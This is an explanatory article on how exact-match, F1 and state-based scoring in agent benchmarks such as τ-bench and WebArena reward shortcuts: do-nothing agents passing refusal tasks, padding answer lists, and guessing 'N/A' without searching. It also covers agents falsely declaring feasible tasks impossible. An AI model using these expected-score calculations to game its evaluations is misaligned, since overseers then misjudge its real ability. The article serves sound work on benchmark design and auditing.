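# How exact-match and F1 scoring can reward shortcuts over careful reasoning in agent benchmarks

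## How exact match and F1 turn an answer into a score

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. Developers use the scores to compare agents and track progress. Most benchmarks score only the result, by comparing the agent's last message, or the final state of a website or database it used, with a reference that people prepared beforehand. They ignore the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations.

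Marking only the result is easy and repeatable, and it lets the agent choose its own method. It also makes the score sensitive to the marking rule. Two common rules for text, exact match and F1, come from research on reading comprehension, where the answer was a few words copied from a paragraph. Under these rules, an agent that does nothing or guesses from memory can outscore one that searches, checks what it finds and qualifies its answer. Much of this follows from simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on the particular agent or benchmark.

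### How benchmarks mark a final answer

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 widely used agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and grouped the scoring methods by the kind of result. For code, a benchmark runs tests. For tasks that change something, such as a booking, it compares the final state of the environment with the expected one. For questions, it compares text, usually in one of three ways: the whole answer must equal the reference, the answer must contain the reference, or an LLM judge (a second language model) decides whether the two mean the same.

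*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely used benchmark, has 812 web tasks set on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. It scores textual answers in three ways. An answer with a standard format must match the reference exactly, a rule taken from the question-answering literature. If only certain key phrases matter, the answer must contain them, and if the wording can vary, GPT-4 judges the answer. For the remaining tasks, a program inspects the site's pages or database. One question is when the user last bought shampoo. An agent has to go through the purchase history and open individual orders to find out, but its score depends only on the answer.

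### Exact match and token F1

The reference answer is called the gold answer. The usual way of comparing an agent's answer with it dates from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages. Every gold answer in SQuAD is a stretch of text from the passage. Before comparing the two answers, the scoring program normalises them by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the agent's answer equals any of the gold answers and 0 otherwise.

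Token F1 gives partial credit. Let P be the words of the agent's answer and G the words of the gold answer, both after normalisation and without regard to order. Precision is the share of the agent's words that also occur in the gold answer, |P∩G| / |P|. Recall is the share of the gold answer's words that the agent produced, |P∩G| / |G|. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2|P∩G| / (|P| + |G|).

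If a question has several gold answers, the best match counts. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its questions.

Partial credit makes sense because two answers can agree on everything that matters and still not match exactly. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored human answers against one another, people reached 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and most mismatches involved inessential phrases. For text copied out of a passage, word overlap is a fair measure of agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the correlation with human judgement as very high for exact match and high for token F1, but only for this copying task.

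Agents write free text, and there the same formula behaves differently. Suppose the gold answer is "Golden Gate Park".

| Agent's answer | Words after normalisation | Words shared with gold | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Gate Park." | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Golden Gate Park, though sources for the 1915 date conflict" | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

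The second answer is right and also mentions a problem in the sources. Its recall is perfect, but six of its nine words do not occur in the gold answer, so precision falls to one third and F1 to 2·3 / (9+3) = 0.50. The third answer names the wrong place but gets an F1 of 2·2 / (3+3) = 0.67. Token F1 therefore ranks the wrong answer above the right one, whereas exact match at least gives both a zero.

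The example reflects a general pattern. If the gold answer has g words, a correct answer that repeats them and adds k words of qualification gets an F1 score of 2g / (2g+k), while a wrong answer that changes one of the g words gets (g−1) / g. The correct answer scores lower when k exceeds 2g / (g−1). That threshold is three extra words for a three-word gold answer and four for a two-word one (the length of most personal names), and almost all useful caveats are longer.

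This happens with real agents. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared token F1 with an LLM judge's verdicts on 1,176 question-answer pairs. An agent that gave a director's birthday as June 16, 1909 instead of June 16, 1911 scored 0.67. In one mathematics question, the answer ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2, scored 1.00 against the gold answer 2ℤ, the even integers, because the scoring program breaks both into the same symbols. F1 also scored correct answers too low, giving 0.00 to "Second" against "2" and to "Autocrat" against "one person" as the answer to who makes the decisions in an autocracy. These examples show that errors occur in both directions, but without a count of how common each type is, they don't show the net effect on a score.

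In one of their cases, the answer "56,000" scored 0.00 against "56000", although the paper defines normalisation as lowercasing and removing punctuation, which should make the two identical. Presumably the program replaces the comma with a space or keeps it. The definition also does not mention articles. If "the" stays in, the qualified Golden Gate answer has ten words and scores 0.46 instead of 0.50. The same answer may therefore have received different scores in two papers that both report "F1".

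One reasonable defence of strict matching is that benchmarks commonly tell the agent what form the answer should take, and ignoring a format requirement is a real failure, as Zhu and colleagues point out. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trains search agents and tests them on seven question sets with exact match and F1, instructs the agent to put its answer between two tags "without detailed illustrations" and gives the single word "Beijing" as an example. An agent that writes a sentence about conflicting sources between those tags has disobeyed. But the format leaves no room for doubt about the answer, so an agent that has found contradictory evidence and an agent that has not looked submit the same word and get the same score.

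The scoring rule matters more when it is also used to train the agent. Liu and colleagues use token F1 as part of the reward for a finished run, and Wan and colleagues name seven earlier papers on deep research agents that trained with it. When Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with the verdict of a cheap LLM judge and kept the rest of the set-up, the agent answered substantially more questions correctly. This is fairly direct evidence that F1 had been steering training away from correct answers. It doesn't show whether agents trained on F1 also learn to drop their caveats, although the extra words in a caveat lower the F1 score.

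### Lists of answers and set F1

Many tasks ask for several items, such as all the countries that meet some condition or all the true statements on a list. Set F1 applies the same formula to items instead of words, with P as the set of items the agent submits and G as the set of correct ones. This removes the problem of differences in wording, provided there is a reliable way to decide when two items are the same. An agent can still try to raise its score by submitting extra items that it doesn't believe are correct.

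Suppose a question has 8 statements, 3 of which are true. An agent that selects all 8 without reading anything has perfect recall and a precision of 3/8, so its F1 is 2·3 / (8+3) = 0.55. An agent that confirms one true statement, cannot settle the others and submits only that one gets an F1 of 2·1 / (1+3) = 0.50.

Selecting everything scores best when the list of options is short and many of them are true. It scores badly on the open web. If 5 American states meet a condition, an agent that lists all 50 scores 0.18. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it ranks agents by set F1 on 900 research questions, and it notes that the metric penalises agents that simply output a large number of guesses. But a few extra guesses can raise the expected score. Suppose an agent's list has m items, c of them correct, so that its F1 is 2c / (m+g), where g is the number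 of gold items. Adding one more item, with probability p of being correct, changes the expected score to 2(c+p) / (m+1+g). This is an improvement whenever p is greater than half the current F1. An agent with an F1 of 0.80 therefore gains on average by adding any item that has more than a 40% chance of being right, including some items it thinks are probably wrong. An agent that submits only what it has verified misses this gain.

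The results of Gupta and colleagues are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. The best agent in their table, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 81.90 but returned exactly the right set on only 66.09% of the questions. On 10.30%, it found every correct item but added wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern hedging, though some of it may be plain error. In one of the failures they print, an agent collected the right candidates and then forgot to apply the last filter. A score computed from the final list can't distinguish that mistake from hedging. For questions with a single answer, they count adding a wrong answer to the right one as a failure, as with "Brazil and Italy" for the winner of the 1994 World Cup.

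Some scoring rules don't penalize extra items. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) examines "subspan exact match", the main metric of an earlier benchmark for questions over document collections. On questions with lists of answers, this metric is a variant of recall, because the agent gets credit if its set includes all the gold answers, whatever else is in it. An agent that returned every name in the collection would score 100%. One item on the checklist of Zhu and colleagues is that substring matching should be robust against an agent that systematically lists all possible answers.

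*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that act as standing office assistants, working from chat messages, logs and documents that contradict one another while new evidence keeps arriving. In 95 of its 337 rounds, the agent has to pick the true statements from a list, and it gets credit only if its selection exactly matches the gold set. The benchmark records precision, recall and F1 for diagnosis but leaves them out of the score, with the stated aim that selecting every option should earn nothing. The average round has 6.38 options, of which 4.46 are correct. On a round with those proportions, an agent that selected every option would get a set F1 of about 0.82, but it gets zero under the exact-set rule. Random selection from a list of 8 options succeeds about once in 256 attempts.

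Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that finds four of five true statements gets zero, the same as one that selects at random. Ji and colleagues report that wrong selections cluster on statements that combine two facts from the same source. Agents recalled each fact correctly but left out the combined statement, so they scored zero for the round. This rule works if the score is meant to guard against blind listing, but it measures partial understanding poorly.

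### When no answer is the right answer

Some questions have no answer, and there are some requests an agent should not act on. For such tasks the gold answer is a null answer: an empty reply, "None", "N/A" or no action. If both sets are empty, F1 is zero divided by zero, so the benchmark's designers have to add a rule for this case.

The way a benchmark scores empty results can inflate precision. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about electronic health records, scores the records that an agent retrieves. When no record is relevant and the agent returns none, precision and recall are both 1. When relevant records exist and the agent returns none, recall is 0 and the benchmark leaves the question out of the precision average. An agent that never retrieved anything would therefore have an average precision of 1, as long as the benchmark has at least one question without relevant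 records. Its average recall would equal the share of such questions, so anyone who compared the two averages would notice the problem. An LLM judge scores the final answers separately.

The best-documented rule for scoring text questions that have no answer comes from SQuAD's second version. In the first version, every question had an answer in the passage, so a model could score well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the passages do not answer, each written so that the passage contains a plausible wrong answer. On these questions, a model that declines to answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0 under both exact match and F1, so F1 gives no partial credit.

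Of the 8,862 questions in the test set, 4,332 were unanswerable, so a program that always declined to answer would score 48.9. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that figure next to their results. The best model scored 66.3 F1 and humans scored 89.5, so the model's score was closer to that of a program that read nothing than to the human score. Without the baseline, 66.3 would have looked respectable. The scoring rule also partly determined how often models declined. A model declined whenever its estimated probability that a question had no answer passed a threshold, which the experimenters set to maximize F1 on a separate development set.

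A system may return an empty reply for different reasons. It may have read the passage and concluded that the answer isn't there, it may have abstained because it was unsure, or it may not have read the passage at all. All three get the same score, and for an agent, which may otherwise run dozens of searches, the third takes by far the least work.

The constant-null baseline is the score of an agent that gives the null answer to every task, and it is easy to work out when it beats an agent that does the work. Let q be the share of tasks with a null gold answer. The constant-null agent scores q. Let a working agent have accuracy a on the other tasks, and let d be the rate at which it recognises null tasks as null. Its score is

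(1−q)a + qd.

The constant-null agent is ahead when q is larger than this, which rearranges to

q > a / (a + 1 − d).

Suppose q is 0.38, the share of airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench that an agent returning nothing passed. If a working agent solves 30% of the ordinary tasks and recognises half of the null ones, it scores 0.62 × 0.30 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.376, while the agent that does nothing scores 0.380. An accuracy of 31% on the ordinary tasks would reverse the order. The table gives the share of null tasks above which doing nothing scores higher, for other values of a and d.

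| Accuracy on ordinary tasks (a) | Recognises no null tasks (d = 0) | Recognises half (d = 0.5) | Recognises 80% (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Hard benchmarks are the most vulnerable. If an agent solves only a tenth of the ordinary tasks and recognises half of the null tasks, an agent that does nothing outscores it once about one task in six is null. The first column is perhaps more troubling, because an agent that always tries to help, and so never returns a null answer, can solve 60% of the ordinary tasks and still score lower than one that does nothing once null tasks make up more than 38% of the benchmark.

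The same reasoning applies to a single question. To maximize its expected exact-match score, an agent should compare the chance that its best candidate is right with the chance that the gold answer is null, and submit whichever is likelier. Before it has done any work, the second chance is q. On a benchmark with q at 0.38, an agent that gives its candidate a 30% chance of being right does better to answer "N/A". If effort counts, it does better still to answer "N/A" without searching. On a benchmark where null is never the gold answer, the second chance is 0, so unless wrong answers lose marks, submitting any candidate that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting "I could not establish this". Under token F1, even a wrong candidate can earn credit, as "Golden Gate Bridge" does with its score of 0.67.

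## The do-nothing agent that passed 38% of τ-bench airline tasks

The 38% in the calculation above comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the software company Sierra's test of customer-service agents. The agent works for an online shop in 115 tasks and for an airline in 50. It has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent. The airline's policy is harder to apply, with rules on payment, baggage, changes and cancellations that can depend on the customer's membership tier and cabin class.

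### How the scorer treats a refusal

When the conversation ends, a program makes two checks and multiplies the results:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to a reference database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every string that the task requires. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. The agent can look up anything and word its replies however it likes. It passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include "54.04" and "41.64".

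Some tasks require no string, so the second factor is 1 whatever the agent writes. In some of these, the correct outcome is also to leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues describe one in which a customer asks the airline to cancel a flight and refund the ticket. A competent agent finds the reservation, sees that the ticket is non-refundable, checks the policy and turns the request down. It passes because the unchanged database matches the reference. An agent that returns nothing passes for the same reason. So would an agent that refused without looking at the ticket, or one that promised the refund and never issued it.

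τ-bench applies exact match to a database instead of a string. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, which is the right answer when the task is to refuse a request.

A stricter comparison would not help. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) replayed a successful run through the official scorer and got a 1. When they corrupted one of the run's database changes but kept its format valid, they got a 0. A run with a wrong required answer also got a 0. The scorer therefore catches mistakes well, including changes to records unrelated to the request, because it compares the whole database. This strictness gives an agent that acts more ways to fail but doesn't affect the score of an agent that does nothing.

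*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional deviation from the correct course in a step that changes the database reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. The scoring rule partly explains this, because a mistaken lookup lowers the score only if it leads to a wrong or missing database change or a missing string.

Yao and colleagues warned that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Their example is an agent that breaks the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, but that agent has at least done most of the job. To check the tasks, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones that it rarely or never passed. This is a good way to find evaluator false negatives and faulty instructions, but it does not find tasks that are too easy to pass.

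### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns immediately, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its airline score was higher than that of all twelve models in Yao and colleagues' published results. GPT-4o was the best of those models with 35.2%, and the other eleven ranged from 34.7% down to 10.8%.

The gap between the do-nothing agent's 38% and GPT-4o's 35.2% is less than one and a half tasks out of 50, which is too small to show that GPT-4o performs worse on these tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a run of one model on 15 retail tasks without changing anything, two results changed from fail to pass, raising the score from 0.733 to 0.867. The gap is much larger for weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo at 10.8%.

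τ-bench also has a measure of reliability, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. GPT-4o's result on retail tasks fell from about 61% for one attempt to under 25% for eight. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% on the airline tasks for any k. A measure intended to favour dependable agents therefore increases its lead over any agent whose results vary.

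Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%. That figure is right for an agent that does nothing, but not for every other agent, because one that reads the policy and refuses has earned its credit on these tasks. GPT-4o must also have failed some of them, since passing them all would have put its score at 38% or higher. Presumably it made changes it should have refused, and on those tasks it did worse than an agent that did nothing.

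The larger problem is that very different agents could score 35.2%. If GPT-4o handled 20% of the null tasks correctly, it must have solved about 45% of the ordinary ones, but if it handled 80% of the null tasks correctly, it solved only about 8% of the ordinary ones. An airline choosing an agent would want to know its success rate on each kind of task.

The weaker models may have benefited from this. Yao and colleagues regard the airline tasks as harder than the retail tasks, and GPT-4o did much worse on them. But Mixtral 8x22B scored higher on airline (31.6%) than on retail (17.7%), as did Gemini 1.5 Flash (26.0% and 17.4%). One possible explanation is that these models often failed to change the database, which doesn't lower the score on a refusal task. The published table does not separate refusal tasks from the rest, so this is a guess.

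Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that outputs the entire database. It scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. It leaves the database unchanged, so it passes everything that the do-nothing agent passes. It also passes tasks in which the customer only wants information, because the required string, sometimes as short as "4", is somewhere in the output. Like subspan exact match on lists of answers, a check for required strings measures recall and ignores precision. Outputting the database adds only one airline task and about four retail tasks to the do-nothing agent's passes, so it is a much smaller problem than passing tasks by doing nothing.

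In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues had found 6%, or about seven tasks. Neither group explains the difference, but a revision of the task files between the two audits could account for it. Both figures are low because few retail tasks end in a refusal, so the scorer distorts retail results far less than airline results.

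### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks for

The audit was part of a broader effort to give benchmark developers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose items fall under three headings. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success. The third heading covers what developers should report. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven and with reporting in all ten. The following items are relevant to the two trivial agents.

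| Item | Requirement | Verdict on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| O.b.2 | An agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer | Not met |
| O.b.3 | The gold answer is complex enough to prevent guessing | Not met |
| O.g.1 | The reference covers every state that a successful run can produce | Met |
| O.g.2 | The comparison covers irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones | Met |
| O.g.3 | The reference state is complex enough that trivial changes do not reach it | Not met |
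| T.10 | Developers look for bugs and shortcuts, for example by inspecting unusual results | Met |
| R.13 | Developers report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing | Not met |

Zhu and colleagues oddly gave τ-bench the point for T.10 because they found no vulnerabilities in its implementation, although their own do-nothing agent had passed 38% of the airline tasks. They may have considered the flaw one of design, not code. Zhang and colleagues' summary of τ-bench similarly records a pass for "null floor" because the scorer gives no credit for form alone, even though they had found five tasks that an empty run passes. Since auditors can find the problem and still record a pass, a published do-nothing score is more useful than a verdict.

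Under R.13, benchmarks should report that number. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, met this requirement. It got credit for reporting how well a search engine did. The test takes very little compute, because an agent that does nothing needs no language model. Zhang and colleagues audited the τ-bench scorer without calling a model.

### Repairs to the benchmark

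The most direct fix is to change the benchmark so that an empty run fails. UIUC Kang Lab, the group behind the audit, announced a patch to τ-bench in the code repository for its *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. According to the lab, a do-nothing agent no longer scores "as high as 38%" after the patch. The announcement does not explain how the patch works or what the agent scores now.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), Sierra's next version of the benchmark, keeps the database check and the required strings. It adds three kinds of check, and each task can use any combination of them. One tests a condition in the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service. Another tests whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". The last tests whether every step of the reference solution occurs in the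 trajectory.

The new version also adds telecom tasks, in which something is wrong with the customer's phone or account. A program builds each task by introducing one or more faults, and it confirms that the task stays unsolved until every step of the solution is complete, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass. This works only because every task has something to fix, so the method cannot produce tasks where the agent should refuse.

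The airline and retail tasks changed much less. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which tests agents on τ²-bench, defines success in both domains only by the database and the required information. An agent that does nothing should still pass any refusal task that requires no information.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the third version, reports fixes to the older tasks and tighter evaluation criteria, many in response to outside audits. The project's code page, Sierra's *τ-Bench*, lists more than 75 fixes and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. The fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. These repairs are worthwhile, but they mostly help in cases where a good agent would have failed. They don't alone stop an agent that does nothing from passing. Removing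 an incorrect action could even make a task passable for such an agent, if that action was the only change the reference expected.

A group at Princeton took a simpler approach and removed faulty tasks. Its "clean" airline set, described on a page titled *Benchmark*, leaves out tasks such as those that are impossible because they refer to past dates. This makes the score more accurate, but an agent that does nothing still passes well-written tasks in which the correct response is to refuse the request.

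Alternatively, a benchmark can require the agent to produce something in every task. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) does this with 16 image-analysis tasks taken from published biology studies. Each task specifies the files that the agent must deliver, and a missing file scores zero, so an empty submission gets an outcome score of zero. A customer-service benchmark could do something similar by requiring the agent to state a fact that it can only get from the database. For a non-refundable ticket, the date and time of the booking would be a better choice than the words "non-refundable", which an agent could guess from the request.

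### Rescaling the score

If the tasks have to stay as they are, the developers can at least subtract what a trivial agent would get. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, use this method for a benchmark in which agents process millions of similar items on a fixed budget. If s is the agent's score, b the score of uninformative fallback answers and a the highest possible score, the rescaled score is

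(s − b) / (a − b).

An agent that gives only fallback answers scores 0, and a perfect agent scores 1. Sonthalia and colleagues apply the formula only to their own three tasks, but it works for any benchmark with a known baseline. On the τ-bench airline tasks, GPT-4o scored 35% and the do-nothing agent scored 38%, so GPT-4o's adjusted score is (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%. The table shows adjusted scores for several of the results that Yao and colleagues published, using the do-nothing scores of 38% and 6% as baselines.

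| Agent | Airline score | Airline, rescaled | Retail score | Retail, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | −5% | 61.2% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.7% | −5% | 44.2% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.6% | −10% | 17.7% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | −44% | 20.0% | 15% |
| Do nothing | 38.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 0% |

After rescaling, Mixtral also no longer appears to do better on the harder tasks. Later models score clearly above the do-nothing baseline. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton, OpenAI's o4-mini model from April 2025 scored 56% with its high reasoning setting, which rescales to 29% if the baseline is still 38%.

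GPT-4o's rescaled score depends on which trivial agent is the baseline, and it falls to −8% with the database-dumping agent. The baseline should be the best score that any agent can get without doing the work, but developers can easily overlook a higher-scoring trivial agent. One task in *Agent in a Bottle* is to extract an attribute, such as the material, from a product listing. In about 1.78 million of 4.77 million cases, the listing does not mention the attribute, and the correct answer is a "no value" marker. The fallback answer for this task is an empty string. If the scorer treats the marker and the empty string differently, an agent that always returned the marker would be right in 37% of cases without reading a listing, but the baseline would not reflect this.

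A more basic problem is that rescaling doesn't distinguish earned credit from unearned credit. An agent that investigated every airline refusal task and refused each for the right reason, but solved none of the other tasks, would get a rescaled score of 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. A negative score can also mislead. GPT-4o may have solved a quarter or more of the ordinary airline tasks, none of which the do-nothing agent can solve, and lost that advantage by making changes it should have refused. Reporting refusal tasks and ordinary tasks separately would show these differences. The do-nothing agent would score 100% on the refusal tasks and 0% on the ordinary ones.

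### Evidence that a refusal was reasoned

The original scoring correctly requires the database to stay unchanged in these tasks, since an agent that refunds a non-refundable ticket costs the airline money. Refusal tasks are therefore worth keeping. But τ-bench tests whether agents can talk to customers and apply a company's rules, and the do-nothing agent does neither. The customer in the refund task gets no reply and doesn't find out that the ticket is non-refundable.

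One experiment gives some evidence about whether real agents refuse for the right reasons. Yao and colleagues removed the policy document from the agent's instructions and reran the tasks. GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Null tasks make up 38% of the set, so GPT-4o passed at most 28% of them without the policy. It evidently does not refuse by default, and at least some of its successes with the policy depended on reading it. The experiment doesn't show how many of those were refusals, because the policy also helps with ordinary tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it made little use of the policy even when it had it.

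For a single run, the trajectory is the obvious place to check whether a refusal was reasoned. The agent should look up the reservation before refusing, and tell the customer the relevant fact and the rule that applies to it. The checks that Barres and colleagues added could cover both, with a required lookup and a plain-language statement about the explanation. Neither is conclusive, since an agent may look up a reservation and ignore what it finds, or decide to refuse first and find a rule afterwards.

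A matched pair of tasks would be stronger evidence. The customer makes the same request in both, but the ticket is refundable in one and non-refundable in the other, and the agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing fails every pair, as does one that always refuses or always refunds. To pass reliably, the agent has to find out which kind of ticket the customer has and act on it. The existing database check can score these pairs without anyone judging the agent's reasoning, but someone would have to write twice as many tasks.

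Developers can also write refusal tasks that still require the agent to act. Yao and colleagues open with an example in which a customer wants to move a basic economy booking to a different destination. The policy forbids this but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer booked 21 hours ago. The agent has to look up the reservation, refuse the change, work out that the customer can still cancel, and offer that instead. The customer accepts, so the correct final database differs from the original and an agent that does nothing fails.

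## How WebArena accepts empty replies and rejects correct work

An agent that does nothing earns points on WebArena too, though far fewer than on τ-bench's airline tasks. WebArena's checks also fail some agents that did what the user asked.

### Three ways of checking an answer

Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 task templates and filled them with different names, products and places to make WebArena's 812 tasks. The table gives an example of each of the three checks on text answers.

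| Function | Rule | Example task | Replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact_match | The reply is identical to the gold answer | Name the customer with the most cancellations | "Samantha Jones" |
| must_include | The reply contains each gold string | Find the name and email address of the customer with a given phone number | Any text containing "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| fuzzy_match | An LLM judge finds the reply equivalent to the gold answer | Compare walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh | Any wording that gives 2h58min for walking and 21min for driving |

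Under exact_match, "The customer is Samantha Jones" scores zero when the expected answer is "Samantha Jones". must_include accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts a reply that lists the right name among a hundred others. The GPT-4 judge can grade both replies correctly if it reads them carefully. Its prompt asks it to help a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and only "correct" earns the point.

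When Zhou and colleagues tested the judge, it agreed with their own verdict on 39 of 40 answers and made no mistakes on 1,800 generated examples of dates and durations in different formats. Later benchmarks have kept the scheme. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious web tasks, uses the same three functions with GPT-4o as the judge.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Some of WebArena's tasks are deliberately impossible, an idea Zhou and colleagues took from the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. One task asks for the contact number of OneStopShop, the benchmark's shop, but the site doesn't give one. In others, the user lacks permission or the site lacks the necessary function. The gold answer is "N/A", and the tasks are meant to test whether an agent avoids making things up. The published success rates imply that there are 36 such tasks, or 4.4% of the benchmark.

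In the original experiments, the prompt told agents to answer "N/A" if they believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the instruction and repeated the runs without it. The table gives their results as numbers of tasks instead of percentages, for agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action.

| Agent | Told it may answer "N/A" | Feasible tasks solved (of 776) | "N/A" tasks passed (of 36) | Total (of 812) |
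|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 67 | 28 | 95 |
| GPT-4 | No | 101 | 16 | 117 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 50 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 47 | 3 | 50 |
| Google's text-bison-001 | Yes | 31 | 10 | 41 |

Without the instruction, GPT-4 solved 34 more feasible tasks and passed 12 fewer impossible ones, so its total rose. GPT-3.5 passed 21 more tasks with the instruction, but 18 of those extra passes were on "N/A" tasks. When GPT-3.5 acted without writing out its reasoning, it solved 38 feasible tasks with or without the instruction, which only raised its "N/A" passes from 3 to 14. A developer who looked only at the total would have kept the instruction for GPT-3.5, although it did almost nothing for users whose requests were feasible.

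GPT-4 gave up on about 426 feasible tasks, but removing the instruction about impossible tasks let it complete only 34 of them. It would presumably have failed most of the others anyway, and a false "N/A" scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. The difference would matter to users, because someone told that a task can't be done may stop trying.

These results are from 2023, when the best agent passed 14.41% of the tasks and computer science students passed 78.24% of a sample. Because agents scored so low, 36 easy passes mattered. text-bison-001 passed only five more tasks than an agent answering "N/A" every time.

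### What an empty reply earns

Such an agent doesn't even have to type "N/A", because the judge also accepts an empty reply on these tasks, as Zhu and colleagues found in their 2025 audit. The judge's prompt defines "N/A" as "not achievable", and GPT-4 apparently treated a blank answer the same way. The do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of the benchmark, which equals the share of "N/A" tasks, so it probably passed all of those and no others.

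The audit also found that must_include ignores extra text, as τ-bench's check for required strings does. In the phone number example, an agent could pass by returning the shop's whole customer list. According to Zhu and colleagues, the problems with WebArena's answer checks overstate performance by 1.4 to 5.2%. If these are percentage points, empty replies alone can't account for the upper figure, because they are worth at most 4.4 points.

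As with refusals on τ-bench, some agents deserve their credit on "N/A" tasks, and the judge's flexibility helps them get it. Without being told about "N/A", GPT-4 still passed 16 of these tasks by explaining why the request was impossible, which exact_match would have rejected. Telling the judge to reject blank replies would easily stop the do-nothing agent from getting credit, but it wouldn't affect an agent that types "N/A" without opening a page.

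The judge also makes mistakes on ordinary questions. In one task, the agent has to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The gold answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, and the judge accepted this even though the total is only 53. The tests on dates and durations would not have caught this error because they checked whether the judge recognised the same time in another format, not whether it could add times together.

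Zhu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether WebArena's judge was validated. They say in their main text that it was not, but in their detailed assessment they give the benchmark credit for validation and cite tests by Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues did test the judge, but their tests were too narrow.

Unlike τ-bench, WebArena checks changes only in the part of the site that the task concerns, so an agent that completes the request but damages something else can still pass.

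### Correct work that fails

The checks also reject successful runs. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of automatic judges, found that rule-based scoring tends to understate the success of web agents. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues measured the effect on a standard selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do similar tasks. In all four, the agent kept a structured memory of its progress.

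Human reviewers examined every run that the automatic evaluator had scored as a failure, checking the state of the site, screenshots, the record of actions and the final answer. They changed a failure to a success only if this evidence showed that the agent had met the request; a claim of success in the agent's own memory was not enough.

| Setting | Passed automatically (of 165) | Passed after review | Successes recovered | Gain in percentage points |
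|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 | 5.45 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 | 7.27 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 | 8.49 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 | 7.27 |

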